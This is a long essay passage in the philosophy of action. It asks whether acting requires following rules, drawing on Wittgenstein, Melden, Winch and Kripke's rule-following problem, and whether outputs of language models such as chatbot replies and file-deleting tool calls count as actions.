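# Whether acting requires following rules, and when the outputs of AI systems are actions

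## What is the difference between an action and a mere movement or output?

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to one. Raising an arm, signing a contract and going for a walk are things people do, while blushing, catching a cold and growing old are things that happen to them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the field's central problem its best-known form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Whenever I raise my arm, it also goes up. If we take its going up away from my raising it, what remains?

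This question is often taken to ask what an action has that a mere movement lacks. My arm may go up because I raise it or because somebody tickles me in my sleep, and on this reading the first case must contain something that the second doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes this reading as common but contested. Some philosophers deny that raising an arm is the arm's rising with something added, just as scarlet is not colour with something added.

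Wittgenstein considers several candidates for what distinguishes raising my arm from its merely rising, and endorses none. The sensation of movement in muscle and joint is not enough, because I also feel my arm rise when someone else lifts it. Wittgenstein describes the reverse case too, in which a person in a laboratory, eyes shut and under an electric current, says he is moving his arm up and down while it stays still. A wish does not explain the difference either. I may hope to draw a circle without a wobble, but when I simply raise my arm I have not first wished that it would rise, and usually I have not tried to raise it. Wittgenstein does point out that I have to wait for my pounding heart to settle but not for my arm to go up. That seems right, but it does not explain why the two cases differ. Later philosophers have proposed that a movement is an action because of its place in a rule-governed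 practice, as A. I. Melden and Peter Winch did in the 1950s, or because it has a mental cause, as in the causal theory of action.

### Actions, intentional actions and agents

An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens to it or in it. The verb "do" is too loose to settle which events are actions. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* grants that people who cough, sneeze, blink or thrash about in a seizure have, in a thin sense, done these things, though they were passive throughout. An action is intentional if, under at least one description, the agent performs it for a reason or with an aim.

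The American philosopher Donald Davidson gives the standard example of an event that is intentional under some descriptions but not others. A woman comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. For Davidson, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are three descriptions of a single event. She intends to flip the switch and turn on the light, but not to alert the burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, on his view, because the event is intentional under at least one description. If she had fainted and fallen against the switch, the burglar would still have been alerted, but the event would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been her action.

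Alvin Goldman, by contrast, treats the alerting as an action distinct from the flipping that generates it. On either view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, action depends on intentional action, so a being incapable of intentional action could not act at all. Many philosophers accept this, but it is a substantive thesis that the definition of action above does not include. The encyclopedia's older entry mentions someone whose fingers idly let go of a sweet wrapper without the person noticing. It would not be absurd to call that a small action with no intention behind it.

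An agent is a being with agency, the capacity to act. Any puzzling case therefore raises two questions, which Hong Yu Wong (2025) distinguishes in *Interrogating artificial agency*: whether the behaviour is an action, and whether the thing that produced it is an agent. If the thing cannot act, none of its behaviour is an action. Philosophers have mostly skipped the question about agents because they wrote about healthy adults, whose agency hardly anyone doubts. Engineers skip it too, although the agency of their systems can be doubted. Wong observes that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, without defending the premise that the systems act.

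We can distinguish the outputs a program produces through learning from those caused by a glitch in a circuit, but Wong holds that this distinction alone does not show that the learned outputs are things the system actively does. Judging whether something is an agent also requires some idea of what its actions would be, so we cannot settle the question of agency entirely on its own.

### Tokens, tool calls and AI agents

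An output is anything an AI system emits, such as a word, a command or a motor signal, whether or not emitting it is an action. Many outputs now come from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula then gives each token i with score zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text is "Your refund is" and the vocabulary holds only "due", "late" and "blue", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such rounds. This description alone does not show that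 such outputs cannot be actions, because raising an arm would look just as unlike an action if we described only the muscle fibres contracting.

A tool call is text that a language model produces and the surrounding software executes. If the model emits the line `delete_file("accounts.csv")` in the agreed format, the software removes the file and adds a report of the result to the model's next input. If the model writes the same line in a reply to a student who asked how to delete files, no file is removed. Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a language model that is given a task and tools and run in a loop of this sort, but calling it an agent does not settle whether it acts.

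If a deletion is an AI system's own action, the system is a candidate for blame alongside the people who built and used it, whereas responsibility for a mere output stays with those people. Some philosophers also tie moral status (mattering for one's own sake) partly to the capacity to act, so whether AI systems can act may affect what people owe them.

### Three things that "action needs rules" can mean

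A being fits a rule when its behaviour matches the rule, whether or not the rule affects that behaviour. It follows a rule when the rule guides it, so that it makes a mistake if it departs from the rule. A hiker who turns left because a signpost points left is following the sign. A sheep that wanders left at the same spot merely fits it, and would not have made a mistake by wandering right. Wittgenstein adds that a person follows a signpost only where there is an established custom of using them, and that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it.

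In *Constitutive Rules*, John Searle distinguishes rules that regulate behaviour people could engage in anyway from rules that make new forms of behaviour possible. Table manners are regulative, since people can eat without them. The rules of chess are constitutive. A player castles by moving the king two squares towards a rook and putting the rook on the square the king has just crossed. Without rules under which these movements count as castling, someone could still move the pieces this way but would not be castling. Philosophers often write constitutive rules in the form "X counts as Y in context C". Indrek Reiland writes, in an article also called *Constitutive Rules*, that many philosophers think rules constitute languages such as English and speech acts such as assertion.

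Someone who holds that action needs rules may then have any of these in mind:

- The claim about kinds: some kinds of action exist only because of rules.
- The claim about agents: only a being able to follow rules can act at all.
- The claim about every action: every single action is a case of following some rule.

The claim about every action entails the claim about agents. If every action is a case of following some rule, then any being that acts follows a rule, and so is able to follow one. (For the argument to cover beings that could act but never have, the claim must be about any possible action, not just the actions performed so far.) The claim about agents does not entail the claim about every action. Suppose that only people can act, that all of them can follow rules, and that one of them performs the action of scratching her ear without following any. Then the claim about agents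 is true, but the claim about every action is false.

Neither of these claims follows from the claim about kinds. Suppose a world contains chess players, as well as spiders that act but cannot follow rules. The claim about kinds holds in that world, because nobody there could castle without the rules of chess. The claim about agents fails, because the spiders act. The claim about every action also fails, because it implies the claim about agents. The argument requires only that this description be consistent, whether or not it fits the actual world. Inferring from chess, voting or marriage that all action depends on rules therefore requires a further premise.

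If the claim about agents is true, then showing that an AI system cannot follow rules is enough to show that none of its outputs is an action. If only the claim about kinds is true, the same finding would show that the system cannot castle and perhaps cannot assert, but it would leave open whether the system's removing a file is ever an action.

### Six test cases

An account of action has to settle whether particular cases count as actions, and accounts are easier to compare when they are applied to the same cases.

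- A knee jerk. A doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap and the patient's lower leg swings out. Wong sets this against a kick that the person makes. The movements may look alike, but the reflex merely happens to the patient, and an account that lets it in as an action is too generous.
- A chess move. A player castles. This is an action if anything is, and it belongs to a kind that depends on rules. Wittgenstein makes even this case less comfortable by imagining two people, from a tribe that has no games, who sit at a board and go through the moves of a game of chess. We would say that they were playing, he thinks. He then has them yell and stamp their feet instead, in a pattern that someone could translate into a game of chess, and asks what right we would have to call that a game.
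- A walk. Someone strolls round the block because the evening is fine. The stroll is as plainly an action as the chess move. Rules may forbid her to cross the neighbour's lawn, but they only regulate the walk, and it is hard to name one that she has to follow in order to be walking.
- A spider crossing a table. The example is the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's. As the encyclopedia's older entry retells it, the spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and these movements have the purpose of getting it from one place to another. If the crossing is an action and spiders cannot follow rules, the claim about agents is false.
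- A chatbot telling a customer that a refund is due. A language model on a shop's website produces the sentence "You are due a refund of £40", and no money moves. A human clerk who wrote the same words would have told the customer something and might have committed the shop to paying. If the chatbot's output is an action at all, it is presumably one of telling or promising, so constitutive rules may matter here in a way that they do not for the walk.
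- A tool call that deletes a file. A language model emits a line of text, software executes it, and a file disappears. As with the burglar, one can describe the event in several ways: the system emitted a string, called a function, removed a file, destroyed the firm's only copy of its accounts. The woman at the light switch meant at least one of the things she did. It is an open question whether the system meant anything under any of these descriptions, and, if it did not, whether the deletion belongs with the spider's crossing or with the knee jerk.

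## Why have some philosophers held that action requires rules?

According to the practice account, a movement is an action because of its place in a rule-governed practice. The account grew out of Wittgenstein's later philosophy in the 1950s. Its defenders wanted an alternative to the view that an action is a bodily movement with a special mental event behind it. A. I. Melden applied the account to simple bodily actions such as raising an arm. Peter Winch, a British philosopher of the social sciences, went further and argued that all meaningful human behavior is rule-governed.

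### Melden's driver

Melden's main example is a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn, as drivers did before cars had indicator lights. The driver's arm goes up, he raises it, and in raising it he signals. Melden asked what makes the arm's going up a case of the driver raising it, first in an article called "Action" (1956) and again in *Free Action* (1961).

The driver's muscles contract when he raises his arm, but muscles also contract in a spasm, so we still need to know what makes these contractions part of an action. A traditional proposal is that an inner act of will, or volition, causes them. If willing is something the driver does, we can ask what makes it a doing and not just an event in his mind, and appealing to another act of will starts a regress. If willing is merely something that happens in him, the proposal joins one happening to another, and it is unclear why the two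 together should amount to an action.

Melden also doubts that a volition could be a cause at all. We can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion it sets off, but we can say which volition the driver has only by calling it the volition to raise his arm. Melden infers that the volition's connection to the raising of the arm is logical and therefore not causal. (Donald Davidson later replied that two events can be cause and effect however we describe them.) *Free Action* extends the argument to motives and desires, and adds that anyone who asks for a man's motive already assumes that he acted. But the motive could still be what makes what he did an action, just as being struck by a mint makes a coin genuine even though anyone who asks which mint struck it already assumes that it is genuine.

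Having rejected inner causes, Melden looks to the driver's training and the practice he takes part in. The driver has learnt to drive among people who give and read signals, and against that background, raising his arm is signalling. He doesn't have to recite the rules of the road to himself, any more than an experienced chess player has to recite the rule for the knight. In *Free Action*, Melden gives the parallel case of buying food, where a system of conventions and laws makes putting pieces of coloured paper into a grocer's palm count as paying him. Melden also counts abstentions as actions, as when a motorist waits for pedestrians to cross. A motorist who is already stationary may do this without moving at all, so an action need not involve a bodily movement that an inner event could have caused.

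Melden notes that, by convention, other road users will take a raised arm in the right circumstances as a signal, whatever the driver intends. Suppose a driver is only pointing out a buzzard to his daughter. The drivers behind will expect him to turn, but it seems more natural to say that he misled them than that he signalled. If so, a movement isn't a signal just because others take it as one. Similarly, a customer who reads "You are due a refund of £40" from the chatbot on the shop's website will take it as telling her something, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot has told her anything.

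Philosophers have disagreed about how strong Melden's claim was. Myles Brand, in the introduction to his anthology *The Nature of Human Action* (1970), took him to hold that a person performs an action only by obeying the appropriate rules, and called this a "Rule-Following" account. Jerome Shaffer had used the milder label "contextual". Davis (1975), who reports both labels, finds Melden's theory more flexible than Brand does and cites chapter 13 of *Free Action* in support.

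The chapter supports Davis. Melden writes there that a man may raise his arm for no reason, or just to stretch his muscles, and that we can correctly call this an action even if no social or moral description applies to it. We could also have the concept of action without our society's particular traffic rules and laws. But *Free Action* holds that to have the concept, we must understand that people's actions can have social and moral descriptions, because a person is a being who takes account of others and is guided by moral and social considerations.

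The man who stretches acts without following a rule, though he is the kind of being who could follow one. His case is compatible with the claim that only a being able to follow rules can act, but not with the claim that every action involves following a rule. However, Melden does not really argue for the claim about agents. He restricts himself at the outset to human beings, who are social and moral, and does not consider animals such as spiders. He shows that our concept of action covers payments and signals as well as stretches, but he would need a further argument to show that a being capable only of stretching could not act.

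### Actions that exist only within a practice

Melden's view best fits examples that John Rawls had analysed in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). Anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood, but only someone playing baseball can steal a base or strike out. The rules of baseball make these actions possible, so they are constitutive in the sense that Searle later gave the word. If a batter asks whether he may have a fourth strike, we assume he is asking what the rules are, because a batter who knew them and still argued that four would be better on this occasion would not have understood what batting is. Rawls treats promising and punishing in the same way.

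Rawls's examples strongly support the claim about kinds, that some kinds of action exist only because of rules, but they make the stronger claims harder to believe. Without baseball, throwing, running and swinging would still be actions. Without the rules of the road, a driver could no longer signal but could still raise his arm. A philosopher who holds that every action requires rules has to show that throwing and running require them too. Rawls himself did not make this general claim, and thought that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life.

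### Winch's argument from meaning to rules

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch discusses meaningful behaviour, by which he means behaviour that has a sense the agent can grasp, even if the agent has no reason for it. One of his examples is voting. A voter must live in a society with a parliament and a government that depends on it, and he must have some idea of how his mark on the paper affects who governs. Winch holds that people who mark the paper and drop it in the box without any such idea are not voting, even if their papers put a government in power.

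His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Meaningful behaviour has a sense, and this sense commits the agent to something further. Someone who slips a piece of paper into a book is using a bookmark only if she has the idea that it will show her where to start reading again.
2. To grasp a sense, an agent must be able to treat things met on different occasions as the same. Someone who uses the name "Everest" must go on using it for the same mountain.
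3. Things are the same only by some standard. Two five-pound notes are the same in value and different in serial number. The rule for using a word or a concept supplies the standard.
4. A person follows a rule only if he could make a mistake. If anything he chose to call "Everest" were thereby Everest, he would not be using the name for anything in particular.
5. A mistake requires a check that does not depend on the person's own say-so, and only other people can provide one.
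6. All meaningful behaviour is therefore rule-governed, and following a rule is something people can do only in a society.

In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, Philip Pettit (2000) accepts the steps from sameness to the possibility of error. He argues that a mind achieves something when it makes contact with the world, and that nothing is an achievement if failure is impossible.

Winch illustrates the later steps with a number series. A writes 1, 3, 5, 7 and asks B to continue. B offers 9, 11, 13, 15, as almost anyone would. A rejects this and says that the series gives 1, 3, 5, 7 twice and then 9, 11, 13, 15 twice. B tries to continue from there, A rejects that too, and so on. However long this lasts, some formula will fit everything A has accepted. If n is the place in the series, the formula 2n − 1 gives the odd numbers. But 2n − 1 − (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)/3 also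 starts with 1, 3, 5, 7, because one of the brackets is zero at each of those places. At the fifth place it gives 9 − 24/3, which is 1, the fifth number in A's series.

Even so, B could eventually say, justifiably, that A was not following a mathematical rule. A's rule was to reject whatever B suggested. Winch concludes that we cannot tell whether someone is following a rule by looking only at what they do. We also have to consider how other people react, and someone else must in principle be able to discover the rule.

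Winch does not require the agent to be able to state the rule. His reason, as Pettit explains, is that a formula has to be applied, and if applying it always required a further formula, nobody could ever begin. Winch finds the same regress in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts that p, and that if p then q, but will not infer q without a further premise that licenses the inference, then another that licenses using that premise, and so on. At some point a reasoner just has to draw the conclusion. Winch therefore tests whether someone is applying a rule by asking whether it makes sense to distinguish a right from a wrong way of doing what he does.

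Winch applies his test to a freethinking anarchist, whom he contrasts with a monk. The monk lives by strict, explicit rules. The anarchist rejects such rules, but he still bases his choices on considerations and may have good reasons for them, and Winch thinks that considerations and reasons presuppose rules. He compares the monk's rules to grammar and the anarchist's to a literary style, which guides a writer without dictating any sentence. The only person he excludes from rule-following is someone in a frenzy of madness, whose behaviour makes no sense.

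On Winch's view, a trained dog does not follow rules either. The dog responds to a command, and a pupil continues the natural numbers beyond 100, because of what has happened to them in the past, but Winch thinks "because" means something different in the two cases. Training has conditioned the dog to respond, whereas the pupil knows how to go on from what he was taught. *Rules and Social Behavior in Peter Winch* (Fairhurst, 2019) illustrates the difference with two people who have learnt to write 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 by adding one each time. When asked to do the same starting from 50, one writes 51 and 52, but the other, who has picked up a habit and missed the rule, writes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 again.

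Winch's own test, however, would by itself count the dog as following a rule, since there is a right and a wrong way for a dog to respond to "sit", at least in its trainer's eyes. Winch excludes the dog by adding that a rule-follower must be capable of reflection, that is, of seeing that one way of going on is right and another is wrong. This requirement makes his account more demanding than the test suggests.

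R. S. Peters, a philosopher of psychology and education, defended a related view in *The Concept of Motivation* (1958). He wrote that "man is a rule-following animal" and contrasted people, who act because they know rules and objectives, with calculating machines. Peters thinks we explain why someone crosses the road to buy tobacco by his aim and the standards of efficiency and social propriety he has learnt. But it is a stretch to treat efficiency as a matter of rules. A man who takes a roundabout way to the tobacconist has chosen badly, but it isn't clear what rule he has broken.

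### Is there a wrong way to go for a walk?

In 1967, Alasdair MacIntyre challenged Winch by asking what would be the wrong way of going for a walk. If there is no wrong way, then by Winch's test going for a walk is not rule-governed, although it is plainly meaningful behaviour.

Winch's defenders might suggest several ways the stroller could walk wrongly. She could hail a taxi, but then she would have stopped walking, whereas a chess player who moves a bishop straight up the board makes a mistake within the game. She could trample the neighbour's flowers, but that breaks a rule about flowers rather than one about walking. The most promising suggestion is that she could get lost or wear herself out. But these are failures because of what she wanted from the walk, and getting lost would have been a success if she had gone out hoping to lose her way.

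If we said she was following the rule "do what serves your purpose", we could keep the claim that every action follows a rule, but it would mean little more than that actions have aims. Every purposive creature would follow that rule, including the spider, if its crossing the table has a purpose. This would also remove the contrast between people and trained dogs, which Winch wanted to keep.

Williamson (1989), in *Following a Rule*, argues that Winch's method can produce only vacuous conclusions. One of his more specific charges, which Fairhurst sets out, is that Winch has confused a true statement with its converse. Where there are rules, there are right and wrong ways of doing things, but it doesn't follow that where there are right and wrong ways of doing things, there are rules.

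The converse also seems to be false. Fairhurst takes an example from an earlier critic, A. K. Saran, who points out that Wittgenstein admits in *Philosophical Investigations* to errors in his previous work. Nobody regards those errors as breaches of a rule. Winch might answer that any false statement misapplies a word and so breaks the rule for using it. But a man who hears the garden sprinkler and says that it is raining may understand the word "rain" perfectly well and just be wrong about the weather. Knowing the rule for "rain" helps explain what he said, but the rule alone doesn't make it false.

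Winch's comparison with literary style has a similar problem. He thinks that if a style can be analysed and learnt, it must have rules. Fairhurst reports Williamson's reply that critics may extract rules from Dostoyevsky's novels that would help someone else write like him, but this does not show that Dostoyevsky applied them. The critics formulated the rules only after he had written the books. Williamson also mentions the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins, who read a critic's description of his style and deliberately tried to play that way. It only confused him, and he gave it up. If Rollins had been following those rules all along, it is odd that trying to follow them confused him. This isn't decisive, since attending to a rule can disrupt a skill that does depend on it, as when someone speaking French thinks too hard about grammar. But it does show that a rule can fit a performance even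 when we have no reason to think it guided the performer.

Williamson also objects that Winch's test shows only whether it makes sense to speak of a right and a wrong way of doing something, not whether the person is in fact following a rule. Suppose a woman on a train is tapping her fingers. It makes sense to suppose that she is keeping time to a tune in her head, in which case a late tap would be a mistake. But she may only be fidgeting, and so not following a rule.

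The anarchist example does not help Winch much either. Fairhurst objects, following Williamson, that even if the anarchist follows rules, we can conclude only that he does, not that everyone does in everything they do. This is a little unfair, because Winch presumably chose the anarchist as the hardest case, and if the hardest case involves rules, easier ones probably do too. But a stroll round the block is much harder to bring under a rule than the anarchist's life, which is full of principles. Fairhurst also seems right that Winch's argument begs the question, since it relies on the anarchist having a "way of life", and Winch already assumes that any way of life involves rules.

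### Incompatible rules and the appeal to intention

Even when a person is following a rule, Winch's test does not show which one. Fairhurst imagines two observers of the same action, one who thinks the agent is following rule x and another who thinks he is following an incompatible rule, y. In Winch's number series, for example, someone has written 1 3 5 7. If he is following the rule for odd numbers, it would be wrong to write 1 next, and if he is following the longer formula, it would be wrong to write 9. Each observer can distinguish a right from a wrong way of going on, so each can claim that the writer passes the test. Winch cannot solve this by asking the writer to state his rule, because he does not require rule-followers to be able to do so.

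Fairhurst finds a second conflict in what Winch writes about voting. There is a right and a wrong way to mark a ballot paper, even when the person marking it has no idea what an election is. So the test implies that this person follows the rules of voting, yet Winch denies that they are voting. Winch's judgement seems correct, but it depends on what the person understands, which the test leaves out.

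As a remedy, Fairhurst proposes replacing rules with intention in Winch's account of meaningful behaviour. On this view, all meaningful behaviour is intentional, but only some of it is rule-governed. An intention is a practical commitment to a particular action, and an agent forms one by acknowledging the commitment. For instance, someone intends to greet a neighbour when she acknowledges what greeting him commits and entitles her to. An observer can tell what she intends if he attributes to her the same commitments and entitlements that she acknowledges.

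Fairhurst defines a rule as a joint commitment that a group keeps up over time and that is strong enough to regulate what its members do later. The members answer to one another for keeping the commitment and understand that they are following a norm. Other people can recognise the rule and judge when someone gets it wrong. An agent follows such a rule if she recognises that her commitments come from it and an observer could attribute the same commitments, with the same origin, to her.

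This account handles the awkward cases well. The stroller acts because she has an intention, but she need not be following a rule, because no joint commitment lies behind her stroll. The man who marks a ballot paper in ignorance is not following the rules of voting, because he does not acknowledge the commitments of a voter. The account also does not identify an intention with a mental state. Fairhurst takes it from Javier González de Prado Salas and Jesús Zamora-Bonilla, who use it to explain how a company can have intentions without having a mind of its own. They add that a company can have commitments only if some people have psychological states at some point.

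Fairhurst also wants the proposal to solve the problem of incompatible rules, but it is less clear that it does. He requires the agent and the observer to have the same rule in view. Suppose both of them say "add two each time". Their words and past behaviour may still leave open what each is committed to at places in the series that neither has reached. Saul Kripke developed this worry into a general sceptical problem about rules in 1982. Agreement between two people eliminates some candidate rules, but if one person's acknowledgement can fit incompatible rules, then so can two people's. The proposal works much better as a reply to Winch on the scope of rules than as an account of how anyone follows one.

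### Winch's second thoughts and Pettit's defence

In the preface to the 1990 edition of his book, Winch admitted that he had been careless in writing that all meaningful behaviour is rule-governed. Pettit quotes one of the changes. In 1958 he had maintained that past experience is relevant to what we do now only because our actions exemplify rules, but in 1990 Winch allowed that the behaviour might instead be "in relevant respects, analogous to behaviour which exemplifies rules".

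This weakens Winch's claim considerably. He no longer has to find a rule for the walk, as long as the walk is enough like following one, and it is hard to say how much likeness is enough. A walk resembles a chess move in that the walker knows what she is doing and could tell us. A spider crossing a table also resembles a chess move, in that it can go well or badly. If being able to go well or badly is enough, Winch's claim excludes very little.

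Pettit thinks Winch gave up more than he needed to. He calls the thesis about rules "fundamentally sound" and thinks the change has no major implications. In his view, the new distinction would make more sense if following a rule were always an intellectual matter, but the regress of formulas shows that it is sometimes purely practical. Pettit's argument shows that the walker may be following a rule she cannot state, but MacIntyre's objection was that there seems to be no wrong way for her to walk. If nobody could walk wrongly, there would be no rule for her to follow, even a purely practical one.

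The better part of Pettit's defence reconstructs how rules come into action. On his reading, an agent's action has a sense for her only because she has concepts under which she can think of it, and having concepts requires her to follow rules. The stroller thinks of what she is doing as going for a walk, and she could misapply that concept, perhaps by calling a bus ride a walk. So she follows rules in thinking of it as a walk, though not in putting one foot in front of the other. This avoids the problem that there is no wrong way to walk, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Winch wanted, because the rules apply to the agent's thinking and not to the walk itself.

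Pettit is more critical of the step from the possibility of mistakes to the need for other people. He accepts that if it were entirely up to me whether I had correctly called a shape "regular", I could not use the word incorrectly, and I would be naming the shape more than describing it. But other people are not the only possible check. Someone who had always lived alone might discover that her judgements go astray in some conditions, such as bad light, and come to treat a judgement as correct only if she made it in good conditions. Pettit believes that human beings do depend on one another for such checks, but that this is a contingent fact about our species. If he is right, a being of another kind could in principle follow rules without belonging to a society, despite Winch's argument.

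Winch's critics can accept that some kinds of action require rules, since nobody can vote, castle or steal a base without the relevant ones. But the claim that every action requires rules fails. Melden's man who stretches his arm is a counterexample, and so is the walk, unless we use "rule" so loosely that any aim counts as one.

The claim about agents is harder to judge. The best argument for it in this literature, which Pettit draws from Winch, depends on two premises that neither philosopher establishes for every being that might act. The first is that a being must have concepts to act at all. Pettit argues only about meaningful or intentional action, so anyone who thinks that spiders act without concepts can accept everything he writes about people and still reject the claim. The second premise is that having a concept involves following a rule, rather than sorting things reliably in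 a way that happens to fit the rule.

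## What does following a rule take, beyond behaving as the rule says?

Following a rule involves being guided by it, not just behaving as it says, but it is not obvious what this guidance consists in. Wittgenstein argues in *Philosophical Investigations* that following a rule cannot always consist in having it in mind, working out what it means for the case at hand, and acting on the result.

He imagines a pupil who has learnt to write out number series when told to. Told to "add 2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and his teacher has checked his work on numbers up to 1000. When she asks him to carry on, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he is baffled, because he thought he was going on in the same way. He has understood "add 2" as we would understand an order to add 2 until he reaches 1000, then 4 until he reaches 2000, with the step growing by 2 at every further thousand.

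The teacher might explain that the pupil should write the next number but one each time. But the pupil has to apply this explanation too, and he may think that the next number but one after 1000 is 1004. If he needed an interpretation to apply the order, he would need another to apply the interpretation, and so on without end. In a sense the teacher meant him to write 1002, but that doesn't help, because she had never thought about that step and could not have thought about every step.

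Wittgenstein derives a paradox from this. Whatever the pupil writes accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so there seems to be no such thing as accord or conflict. He responds by rejecting the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. An ordinary pupil writes 1002 "blindly", by which Wittgenstein means without choosing between readings of the order.

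The hiker doesn't choose between readings of the signpost, but neither does the sheep that wanders left at it. Unlike the hiker, the sheep hasn't been trained in a custom. That is surely part of the difference, but it doesn't yet explain why 1002 is the right continuation and not just the usual one.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made the problem more precise in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He offered the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. The problem is worth answering even though Kripke did not endorse the argument as his own view and, according to Verheggen in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, most commentators rejected it as a reading of Wittgenstein.

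Suppose that Ruth has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she previously meant a different function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Ruth has answered 5 to "2 plus 3" and 12 to "7 plus 5". Both answers are also correct for quus, as is 112 for "56 plus 56". If she meant quus by "plus", she should now answer 5 to "68 plus 57" to keep using the word in the same way. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks what fact about Ruth makes it true that she meant the sum.

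Ruth might reply that she learnt to add by counting. To add 68 and 57, she puts 68 marbles with 57 marbles and counts them all. But she has only done this with small heaps, and the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting a heap is usually the same as counting it. But if the heap was formed from two heaps, one of which had 57 or more members, one says "5". Ruth might also reply that plus is a simpler hypothesis than quus. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which function she meant.

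He thinks that even someone who knew everything about Ruth's behaviour and her mind would find nothing that made what she meant addition, so the problem is not just that Ruth cannot know what she meant. The same argument applies to what she means now, and to words that have nothing to do with arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains that meaning blue by "blue" is analogous to following a rule, because it makes some uses of the word correct and others incorrect. So if nothing determines which rule Ruth is following, then nobody means anything by any word.

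### Dispositions and mistakes

The most popular answer appeals to what Ruth was disposed to do. Before anyone asked her about 68 and 57, she would have answered 125 if asked. Perhaps for her to mean addition was to be disposed to answer this way. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg 2011) distinguishes three objections that Kripke raises to this answer.

Ruth's dispositions are finite. Addition gives an answer for every pair of numbers, but some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing them in full. Many functions agree with addition on every pair she could handle but differ from it on others. Defenders reply that Ruth may be disposed to give sums even when her lifespan or memory prevents her, just as salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in a saturated solution. Kripke doubts that we know what she would do with a brain big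 enough for such numbers. We could stipulate that she would go on giving sums, but that would assume she meant addition.

She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she often forgets to carry. She adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and arrives at 115. If she means whatever function she is disposed to compute, then she means a function other than addition, for which 115 is the right answer, and she hasn't made a mistake. We could again consider only what she would do in good conditions, but then we need a way to pick out those conditions other than as the ones in which she adds correctly.

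Ginsborg thinks the most important objection is that dispositions do not make answers correct or incorrect. If Ruth means addition, she should answer 125, whether or not she will. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but a spoonful that fails to dissolve has not made a mistake. Critics have disputed whether meaning has consequences for what people ought to do, so Ginsborg gives the objection a modest form. She claims only that if Ruth meant addition, we can call her answers correct or mistaken, not just say whether they give the sum. Having meant addition yesterday does not oblige Ruth to mean it tomorrow.

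One might instead say that meaning addition is a basic state, one we cannot explain in terms of dispositions or anything else. Kripke finds this view irrefutable but desperate, since it leaves the state mysterious. The view's defenders answer that he had no right to demand a reduction. That reply is fair, but it doesn't address a further difficulty that Ginsborg takes up from Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright. What a person means also seems to help explain what they do. We expect 125 from Ruth because she means addition, and it is unclear why a basic state of this kind would affect her answers.

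### Can a whole community be wrong?

Kripke's own answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for the fact and ask instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. A teacher says this of a child once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough and the wrong ones look like slips in adding. If we consider Ruth alone, we can say that she does what seems right to her, but we have no basis for saying that she is right. Winch, as we saw, also thought that there can be no mistakes without a check by other people.

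Everyone in a community might be wrong together. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi, calculated by hand. He had gone wrong at the 528th place, and nobody noticed until the 1940s. If the correct digits were the ones the community accepted, Shanks's digits were correct for seventy years and became incorrect when someone checked them. We could say that the correct answer is the one the community would give after checking properly, but then we would have to explain what makes a check proper, which is the problem of good conditions again with more people.

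Kripke saw this and denied that "the right answer" means the answer most people would give. On his view, people who recalculate pi and disagree with Shanks are entitled to say that he was wrong and that everyone who copied him was too. But this doesn't identify anything that makes what they say true. Wright (1984) stresses that, on Kripke's interpretation, the solitary speaker and the community are not in the same predicament. That may be so for the solution, since members of a community can check one another. But the sceptical argument itself seems to apply to both, since we can define a version of quus that diverges from addition only for numbers larger than any a human being has ever added.

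In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit gives other people a more limited role. People who act together and learn from one another can recognise that when they classify something differently, at least one of them is not operating properly. Disagreement is then evidence of a mistake, but the majority isn't automatically right, so the account allows for the case of Shanks. But to say that someone is operating properly is already to assume that there is a right way to go on, which is what the sceptic wanted explained.

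### Ginsborg's child and parrot

Ginsborg thinks Kripke went wrong early on by assuming that Ruth can be confident she ought to say 125 only if she is first confident about what she meant by "plus". In Ginsborg's view, 125 is the appropriate thing for Ruth to say given her past answers, whether or not those answers expressed any rule.

Ginsborg's main example is a child who has learnt to count by twos from listening to other people, as children learn to count by ones. She doesn't know what "40 plus 2" means, but she recites the series up to 40 and confidently continues with 42. If someone asks whether she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next or belongs there. She cannot cite a rule, and Ginsborg thinks she may not even have a conception of what the steps have in common, yet she takes 42 to be appropriate. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness "primitive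 normativity" because it does not depend on the child's first recognising a rule.

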